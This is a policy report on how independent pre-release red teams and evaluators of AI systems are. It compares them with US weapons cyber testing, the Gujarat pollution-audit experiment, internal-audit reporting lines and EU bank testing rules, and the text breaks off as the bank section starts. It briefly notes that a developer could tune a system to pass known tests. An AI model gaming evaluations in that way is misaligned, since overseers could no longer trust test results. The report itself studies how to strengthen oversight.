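# Who security testers answer to: the independence of red teams that test AI systems before release

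## What independence means for a security tester

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. As part of that testing, security testers try to break the system, turn it to harmful use, or show that it can do something dangerous. Some testers work for the team that built the system. Others work for another department, a hired firm, a government institute, or a research group that has no contract with the company. Their position matters because the builders usually want to release the system, and a tester's findings can delay or stop the release. Independence is freedom from the builders' influence over the tester's appointment, pay, scope, access, conclusions and publication, and a tester can have it in some of these areas but not others.

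A red team is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses the builders missed. The colour comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through American simulations of the Cold War to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. In AI the term is used more loosely, often for people who repeatedly prompt a model to elicit behaviour its developer has prohibited. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none remains. When a team finds nothing, the value of that result therefore depends on how thoroughly it searched.

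A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. In its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes skilled testers imitating an adversary under limits of time, resources and skill (reproduced in *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, Center for Threat-Informed Defense). NIST leaves how independent the testers must be to a risk assessment (copy of the catalogue at Open Security Architecture). Where NIST asks for an independent tester, it means someone with no conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the target (reproduced in *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team*, STIG Viewer). On a plain reading, an employee from an unrelated department could qualify.

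A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it carries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, include both red teaming and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, among its methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish evaluation from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. They use "audit" for a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims. The distinction between evaluation and verification matters for independence because a tester who only verifies is confined to the claims that the developer chose to make.

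Pre-release testing takes place after a model is trained and before a person or body with the authority to block it decides to release it. At the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, and outsiders may support either stage. The developer then reports the tests and results in a system card published with the model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) relay complaints that developers give outside evaluators very little time and withhold details of the model. They also want checks to continue after release, since a result becomes outdated once the system changes.

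The common labels sort testers by their relation to the developer. In first-party testing the developer uses its own staff, in second-party testing it hires outsiders, and in third-party testing the testers are outsiders it does not pay. These definitions are not settled. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an article on audit policy, reserves "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, or a firm that the counterparty hires, and notes that some people call a company's own paid consultant a third party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines "third party" most broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another employee of the developer might count. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement of "third-party testing" unless they know who hired the testers.

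### Six questions in one word

A security tester's independence can be broken into six questions: who appoints the tester, who pays, who receives the report, who sets the scope and the access, who may publish, and who can compel a fix. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s committee review of Space Shuttle software, addresses several of these questions by distinguishing three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the testers took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem, preferably with their own tools. Managerial independence means that an outside organisation decides what to test, how and when, and which issues require action. Financial independence means that the developers cannot divert the testing budget.

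The committee then described four arrangements. In the "classical" form, the testers have all three freedoms. For example, the US Navy had one laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another check it. In the "modified" form, a separate company does the checking but is funded and directed by the organisation that also directs the developers. "Internal" testers belong to the developing company and answer to a different level of its management. "Embedded" testers answer to the same level as the developers, and the committee thought that they could "only barely be thought of as independent". In AI, "embedded" now means almost the opposite, because an embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Real organisations combine features of these categories. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center answered to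 the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but got part of its funding from that programme.

Outside evaluators test an AI system when its developer invites them or commissions and pays them, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also discuss a cap on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other fields set the cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that with so few frontier developers to serve.

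Who receives a tester's report depends first on the reporting line, the chain of managers who oversee the tester and decide the tester's pay, tasks and career. The National Academies committee wanted findings to reach the developers and the managers of the whole system at the same time, which leaves the developers no chance to edit them first. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and would publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

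Different parties can also control the scope of a test and access to the resources it needs. Adan and colleagues distinguish "design authority" (who decides what to test and how) from "infrastructure authority" (who controls the computing power, data, money and model access). In a 2025 exercise among government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of them running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that those with design authority but not infrastructure authority were never more than partially independent. The sample is small, and the projects often depended on providers of cloud credits and computing power rather than on the company under test. But the problem seems general, since a tester who chooses what to test can still lose resources that someone else controls.

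Another power is editorial control, the right to decide what a published report says, subject at most to narrow redactions. A tester with this right may still lose access before the next model, and the right to publish doesn't include the right to have a problem fixed. If nobody outside the team building the system can order a fix, the tester's remaining option is to persuade whoever decides whether to release it.

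Large companies, especially banks, often arrange their internal controls in "three lines". The first line is the operating teams, which build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the operating teams but still answer to the company's executives. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, so that no manager whose work it examines controls its findings. A red team inside a product group belongs to the first line, however adversarial its methods. If it moves into a risk department, it reports to different managers but still works for the same company.

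### From flaw to repair

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Testing removes a flaw only if the scope covers it, a tester finds it and reports it, and the developer repairs it. Both dependence on the developer and distance from it can do damage at each of these steps.

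Builders who set the scope of a test can make it too narrow, whether from optimism, a deadline or a wish for a clean result. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, though they cite only one example. Blind spots can also arise when everyone acts in good faith. According to CSET, most red-team exercises examine a model in isolation and so miss failures that arise when it exchanges data with other services. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) adds that a system may look free of discrimination only because nobody put discrimination on the red team's agenda. Insiders have one large advantage in setting the scope, because they know which systems exist. A developer may run a dangerous system only internally, or offer a less guarded version to selected customers, and an outsider who tests the public product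 will not see either.

Testers search less effectively when they share the builders' assumptions. The National Academies committee thought internal teams were prone to errors of omission because they work in the same organisation and culture as the developers. NASA writes in its handbook for software engineers that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems. The US Air Force told the committee much the same. These organisations ran or bought independent testing but had no comparison group, so their testimony deserves weight as experience but doesn't measure the effect of independence.

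Separation from the developer also helps testers find flaws. Outsiders can keep their tests secret, as *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends, so that the developer cannot tune a system to pass them. But insiders already know much that outsiders must learn from scratch. An outsider with "black-box" access, who sees only what goes into a model and what comes out, cannot examine many safety-relevant properties at all, even when free to choose the questions.

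When testers report their findings, the danger is that they will soften them. Peer pressure can delay an internal team's findings, and a team that sits among the developers may approve a faulty group decision without noticing. Payment and access can put similar pressure on outsiders. Adan and colleagues use the researcher Meredith Whittaker's idea of structural capture, in which people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. Closeness to the developers can also help with reporting, because a tester whom the engineers trust can pass on a suspicion before having proof. A researcher with no contract may not know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many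 of the researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels.

Remediation means repairing a flaw or reducing the harm it can do, and a retest checks that the repair works. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming is only for show if the organisation does not track the findings, rank them, act on them and check the fixes. A manager who controls both the launch date and the list of repairs has a reason to defer the slow ones, and a tester who works under that manager will find it hard to object. But distance also slows repairs. In the Air Force's experience, the further the testers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Outside reports may also lack details engineers need, such as the exact version of the model and whether the reporter used it through a website or another product.

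Good organisation can resolve some of this conflict. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) calls for the independent team to follow each issue it raises through to closure, and for its managers to promote technical exchange with the developers. The testers report to separate managers but still talk to the engineers.

### An invented example

The numbers in the table are all invented to illustrate the trade-off. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, so multiplying the four gives the share of flaws that get repaired.

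| Team | Scope covers the flaw | Tester finds it | Tester reports it | Developer repairs it | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | about 30% |
| Outside | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | about 12% |
| Outside, wider scope | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | about 19% |
| Inside, protected reporting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 41% |

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws. The inside team can examine 900 of them, finds 540 and reports 378, and the developer repairs about 302. The outside team hardly ever softens a finding, but it can examine only 500 flaws. It finds 250 and reports about 238, and the developer repairs about 119. The outside team's independence raises the chance of an honest report from 0.7 to 0.95, but its distance from the developer lowers the chances that a flaw is examined, found and repaired, so fewer than half as many flaws are repaired.

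Widening the outside team's scope to 0.8 raises its reports to 380, almost the same as the inside team's 378, but the developer still repairs only 190. The whole remaining gap comes from the repair step, which a more candid tester can't change but someone with power over the developer might. The bottom row changes only the inside team's freedom to report, for example by letting it report to the board. That would raise repairs from about 30% to 41%, if the engineers still cooperated with the team as much as before.

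A company can use both of the original teams. If the flaws each team missed were statistically independent, the two together would get about 39% of flaws repaired. Hard flaws are probably hard for both teams, which would lower that figure, but an outside team that looked mainly where insiders are not allowed to look would raise it. The model also gives trivial and catastrophic flaws equal weight. If the flaws that insiders soften or drop are the ones that would stop a launch, a team that gets 12% of flaws repaired could be worth more than one that gets 30% repaired.

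## American weapon systems: independent testers whose findings were not repaired

The US Defense Department tries to break into the computers in its own weapons before it gives the weapons to troops. Software now helps target missiles and maintain a pilot's oxygen supply, so an attacker who took over a weapon's computers could wreck a mission or kill the crew. The testers work outside the offices that build the weapons. Government auditors have described what the testers found and, in less detail, how the builders responded.

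### Who tests a weapon

A programme office manages the development of one weapon, plans its cybersecurity and installs its protections, usually through a contractor. Late in development, while there is still time for repairs, an armed service's test organisation has a red team attack the weapon. The team works for the service that wants the weapon but not for the office building it, so it is roughly what the National Academies committee called an "internal" tester.

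The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests from outside the services. Congress created the Director's office in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) traces its origin to concerns that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed to oversee them. The Director is nominated by the President, confirmed by the Senate, advises the Secretary of Defense and reports to Congress every year, so the manager of a weapon programme should have no power over the Director's career or conclusions.

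But the Director's job is to evaluate and report, and other people decide what happens next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists the main roles in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). One official decides whether a programme may enter its next phase and answers for its cost and schedule. Another decides whether the remaining cyber risk is low enough for the system to go into operation.

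### What the red teams found

For that study, GAO's staff read reports of cyber tests on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, including at least one programme from each service. They also interviewed the military test organisations and officials from nine programme offices. They chose the nine to cover different services and kinds of weapon, so what they learned from the interviews can't be generalised to every programme. Because the flaws are classified, GAO named no weapon and kept some examples vague. It also warned that a flaw found during development may be gone by the time the weapon reaches troops.

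Even with those limits, testers found cyber flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission in nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and took full control in a day. The teams used basic to moderately advanced tools, and poor password management was a common problem. A test official cautioned GAO against reading much into such times, since a determined adversary could spend months or years on a break-in.

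Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice although it was deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped reacting to it. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Teams with so little time look for the easiest way in and leave other flaws unexamined. One weapon ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to test, so the contractor's ownership of the network limited the test even though the contractor didn't employ the team.

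Some programmes went untested. The Director's office and the services' testers said that, until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cyber assessments by arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements.

### The programme offices' reply

Many of the programme officials GAO met believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never gone through a cyber assessment. They cited the security controls they had installed as evidence, but the red teams routinely got past controls that were badly set up.

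Some officials whose weapons had been tested disputed the results as unrealistic. In one programme, they objected that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. In another, the testers had asked for details of the weapon's design, and officials thought a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out problem areas.

The test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed these objections. They answered that an adversary isn't limited to a few weeks and a small budget, and that the extra information lets a red team imitate a more capable attacker.

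That seems right, since a foreign intelligence service could spend years collecting what a red team gets by asking. But the officials' objection has some merit. A break-in that starts from privileged knowledge proves that the flaw exists. It is weaker evidence of how soon an enemy would find the flaw, which a manager who can't fix everything at once also needs to know. The objection is a much weaker excuse for the failures of detection, because the operators should have noticed a noisy intruder no matter how much the intruder had learned beforehand.

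### Known flaws, left open

In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier cyber assessment, and the red team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error. Another red team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

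GAO chose these cases as illustrations, so 1 in 20 is not a repair rate for American weapons in general. By the officials' own account, they received the finding and worked out a solution, but it was not carried out because of a failure somewhere between the programme office and its contractor. Without the second test, which revealed this failure, the programme office might well have gone on treating the problem as solved.

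Some repairs are slow for practical reasons. Officials in one programme were supposed to install software updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing an update on a complex weapon can take months. A faulty update in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons must return to particular locations before crews can update them. Adding security late also costs more than designing it in, although GAO doesn't trace any specific unrepaired flaw to a lack of money.

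Secrecy also prevented the officials who assessed weapons' flaws for the Secretary's office from sharing what they learned about specific flaws with other programmes. Designers could therefore repeat a mistake that a red team had already found in another programme's weapon.

In a 2020 follow-up audit, DODIG-2020-067, the Defense Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined how parts of the department had dealt with flaws that cyber red teams had reported. One recommendation was that the head of US Southern Command, a military headquarters and not a weapon programme, should rank the risk of every unrepaired flaw in the red teams' reports and act immediately on the high-risk ones. Any that the command couldn't deal with at once should go into a command-approved plan of action with milestones.

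These instructions concern priorities and record-keeping, which suggests that the command had red-team findings but no full list of who would fix what by when. The federal register of inspectors general's reports still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open in June 2026, more than six years after they were made.

DoD OIG found a similar pattern in a wider count. It followed up on 656 cybersecurity recommendations and found that the department had done enough to close 197, or 30%. The other 459 were still open in August 2020, and the oldest dated from 2011. These recommendations came from auditors, not red teams, and many concerned management. The total also includes recommendations from the most recent year's reports, which the department had had little time to carry out.

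A repair rate for the weapons themselves would be more useful. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) was to cover the correction of flaws found in the cyber testing of acquisition programmes. The project seems to have ended early, since the office filed its January 2020 memorandum on it under "termination".

In 2017, GAO also reported that the department's Principal Cyber Advisor had closed the task of assessing weapon systems, using criteria that did not reflect whether the work had been done. It recommended that the adviser change the criteria to reflect this.

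Testers who didn't answer to the programme offices found serious flaws that those offices had missed or played down, and recorded them in reports that auditors could later read. Their independence probably explains some of this, given how confident the programme officials were. But no study compared these red teams with teams employed by the programme offices, so the size of the effect is unknown. Repair depended on whether one person owned the fix and checked the contractor's work, whether anyone kept a ranked list of unrepaired flaws, and whether there was time and money to change a finished weapon. The red teams controlled none of these.

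### Stricter rules, then a smaller office

By 2018 the department had begun to tighten its rules. GAO counted at least 15 policies and guidance documents issued or revised since 2014, and Congress had ordered an evaluation of each weapon system's cyber flaws by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to judge the effect of these changes, partly because some applied mainly to new programmes that would not reach operational testing for years.

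Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, relays the Director's finding that red teams were having more difficulty getting into the department's networks. But the Director's office added that the defences were not improving faster than the adversaries.

In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director's office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It also ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior executives on leave. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. He appointed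 Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

One argument for accepting less testing is that troops who wait years for a better weapon are also at risk. Hegseth made this argument in a November 2025 speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

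GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examines the results of the staff cut. Its staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Press accounts use other baselines, such as 126 authorised posts. The unit for cyber assessments fell from 10 posts to 5 and then rose to 9, a fuller recovery than in most of the office. The Director oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Not all of that drop comes from the cut. Military Times lists finished tests, cancelled programmes and mergers among the reasons.

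The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track route for buying weapons to avoid some testing requirements. In February 2026 the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route, according to Military Times. GAO identified a risk but confirmed no case of a weapon reaching troops with a flaw that the smaller office had missed.

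Quade's account is more favourable. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, he writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between tests run by contractors, developers and operational testers. Testers who join a programme early can find cyber flaws while they are much cheaper and easier to fix, which would help with repairs, the step that failed in GAO's examples. But the Director's office would rely more on data from the contractors and programmes it is supposed to judge.

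Early contact doesn't guarantee action, though. The same annual report repeats recommendations from the two previous years about the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations. DOT&E also lacks the data to say whether the architecture could keep working under cyber attack. To test it adequately, DOT&E needs Cyber Command, the organisation under test, to schedule regular tests and invest in test facilities.

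The Director was well protected against programme managers, but a Secretary of Defense could still shrink the office and choose its acting head within a day. The office's reports also stopped being public in August 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them, although the law requires the office to put its annual reports online. A department official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied in a letter that publication helps ensure that critical deficiencies are fixed. Without the reports, nobody outside the department and Congress can check whether a recommendation is repeated from one year to the next.

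## Experiments on auditors: who pays and who receives the report

No study of the American weapons programmes compared red teams that answered to the builders with red teams that didn't, but researchers have made similar comparisons with auditors. Some of these auditors measured pollution from factories, and others rated the risk of fraud inside companies. Their work differed from security testing, but they faced a similar pressure, since people with influence over their income or career might prefer a clean report. The researchers decided which auditors worked under which arrangement, so they could separate the effect of the arrangement from coincidence.

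### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

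*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system in which plants could shop around for a favourable report, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices some auditors probably never took the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

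Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for a new arrangement, while the rest kept the old one. Each selected plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they found. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

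Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the untreated plants, without telling the auditors there that this might happen, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both arrangements.

At the untreated plants, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant to be within the limit.

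The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the treated plants' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Several audit firms worked for both treated and untreated plants at the same time and reported higher pollution at the treated ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

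About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty untreated plants account for part of the estimated difference. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

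The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit. This may help explain why honest findings led to repairs in Gujarat but often didn't in the weapons programmes, whose testers could not order a fix.

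### Which part of the reform worked

The treated plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of them would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can still pick a lenient one. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing a better audit.

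Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to untreated plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, provided nothing else changed at the treated plants at the same time. Repeat readings may also have had an effect, though the evidence is more tentative. Auditors reported more accurately at untreated plants if the colleges had recently repeated readings at another of the auditors' plants, perhaps because the auditors realised that someone might check.

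Both clues concern checking auditors' work and rewarding accuracy. Neither isolates the effect of stopping the plant from choosing or paying its auditor. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole reform worked over two years, but it gives little support to the claim that independent payment alone would have been enough.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Who receives the report is a separate question from who pays. A company's internal auditors may report to its managers or to the audit committee of its board. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed bank lending officers, who believed that internal auditors who reported to senior management gave less protection against fraudulent accounts than those who reported only to the committee.

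Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this belief in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. They varied the level of fraud risk and compared auditors who reported to management with auditors who reported to the audit committee. Those who reported to the committee rated fraud risk lower. They saw more personal danger in bringing a high rating to the committee than to management, and the researchers attribute the lower ratings to this perceived threat.

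One possible reason is that auditors who report to the board still depend on managers. Norman, Rose and Suh (2011) write in *The Effects of Disclosure Type and Audit Committee Expertise* that managers control or influence internal auditors' pay, budgets, workload and job security. An auditor who bypasses them to report bad news to the board may suffer for it later. The researchers also asked 73 heads and deputy heads of internal audit how large a correction they would demand to a misstated lease. Participants who read about an audit committee with more financial expertise thought it had more power over management, but they didn't demand larger corrections.

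Audit committee members may also dislike bad news. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, a 2010 press release from the University of New Hampshire, describes research on how they respond to anonymous allegations. Members tended to find an allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations, which gave them a reason not to investigate.

Other studies have reached different conclusions. In *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, Eller (2014) reviewed earlier work and concluded that it generally supports having internal auditors report to the audit committee, though much of it consists of surveys and interviews. In one doctoral experiment, practising internal auditors rated control risk higher when their chief reported mainly to the committee's chair. They also rated fraud risk higher, but that difference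 was only marginally significant.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines*, gave 79 internal auditors a case about a large investment on which managers and the audit committee disagreed. When the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the reporting line did not affect the ratings. But auditors made more favourable recommendations about the investment to the committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected.

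An auditor's next job may therefore matter as much as the current reporting line. In Eller's experiment, internal auditors whom the company was preparing for management posts were less likely to report a fraud to their superior, whether it amounted to 1% or 30% of the company's net income. Hoos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013). In it, auditors who expected to become senior managers were less objective, and giving the audit committee more power also reduced objectivity. But Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found no significant difference between the judgments of future managers and career auditors, whichever reporting line they had.

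Another weakness of these experiments is that, unlike the Gujarat one, they rely on written cases, where a rating of fraud risk has no true value to compare it with. The 2010 result shows that who receives the report can change a rating, but the higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Written cases also can't reproduce the fear of losing a job. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) reports a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Some had heard that they would be fired.

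Given that pressure, the experiments don't justify leaving auditors under management. But they suggest that reporting to the board won't make auditors candid if managers still control their pay and promotion, or if the directors don't want to know what the auditors find.

### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat reform depended on repeat measurements, which worked because pollution has a true value. Repeat readings didn't match exactly, since emissions vary from day to day, but the differences averaged out over hundreds of readings. Some AI tests can also be checked by repeating them. An outsider can re-measure a benchmark score if they get the same version of the model, the same settings and the same test problems. Someone else can also try to reproduce a flaw that a red team reports.

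A red team's failure to find a flaw is much harder to check. If a second team finds a flaw that the first did not report, the first may have hidden it or skimped on the search, or it may have searched honestly but been unlucky or had less time. The second team also needs access from the developer, who may have changed the model in the meantime.

One way around this would be to plant known flaws in a system and count how many the testers report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this by Rahman (2012), in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution already varied on its own. AI models don't vary in this way, so someone would have to create the flaws.

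An invented example shows how many planted flaws a test might need. Suppose an honest team finds and reports 60% of the planted flaws, while a lenient team finds just as many but doesn't report a quarter of them. With 20 planted flaws, the honest team would report 12 on average and the lenient team 9. Luck alone would typically move either count by about two, so a single test could easily mislead. With 200 planted flaws, the averages would be 120 and 90, and luck would typically move each count by about seven, so the two teams would be easy to tell apart. But 200 realistic flaws would take a lot of work to create, and the test would only measure how well the testers find kinds of flaws that someone had already thought of.

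Assigning auditors independently is easier to copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to a group of outside auditors not selected by the developer, since a developer might choose favourable ones. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to sensitive evidence than a public authority would.

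Randomly assigning AI testers would be harder. In Gujarat, one auditor could replace another because they followed standard procedures and 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's first year. AI testers are more specialised, so a lottery could send an expert in computer intrusion to judge whether a model gives dangerous advice about chemistry. Testers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for complex work.

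AI testers could also be paid from a central pool, and *Outsider Oversight* reports support for such a fund in the literature on auditing. The size of the fee would matter as well as its source. The researchers in Gujarat set the fee high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. A fund that paid AI testers too little would encourage shallow tests.

Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to apply to red teams, because someone has to know the right answer. A bonus for each flaw found would reward effort, but it would encourage testers to pad their reports with trivial flaws and neglect the difficult ones. It would also give them no reason to be careful about calling a system safe.

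Brundage and colleagues propose several milder measures, including public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a developer, and limits on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit. Where developers pay their auditors directly, they think publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality. Such rules are easier to introduce than a rebuilt market, but Gujarat's old system also had rules to limit conflicts of interest, and they failed when hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

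Gujarat's audit market may be unusually bad, since auditors there sold reports for less than the measurements cost. An AI evaluator with a scientific reputation has more to lose from a false report, and in a field with so few evaluators, it would find it hard to recover from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in a market with few firms, but add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not produced reliable reporting without a regulator's oversight.

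## European banks: rules for when a company may use its own attackers

Financial supervisors in the European Union (EU) follow security tests of major banks from the first plan to the last report. The banks choose and pay the testers, and some financial companies may use their own staff. But a public authority can reject the scope, the testers and the plan of attack.

The European Union adopted these rules in December 2022 as part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial companies protect their computer systems, and they have applied since January 2025. Articles 26 and 27 cover threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team copies the methods of the company's likely attackers and uses them on its live systems. Selected companies must run such a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask them to test more or less often.

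The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding technical standards for each step. It also covers which companies the authorities should select, chiefly banks important to the whole financial system, stock exchanges, and very large payment companies and insurers. The Commission modelled the standards on a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current edition, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), describes how to run a test but isn't legally binding.

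### One test from start to finish

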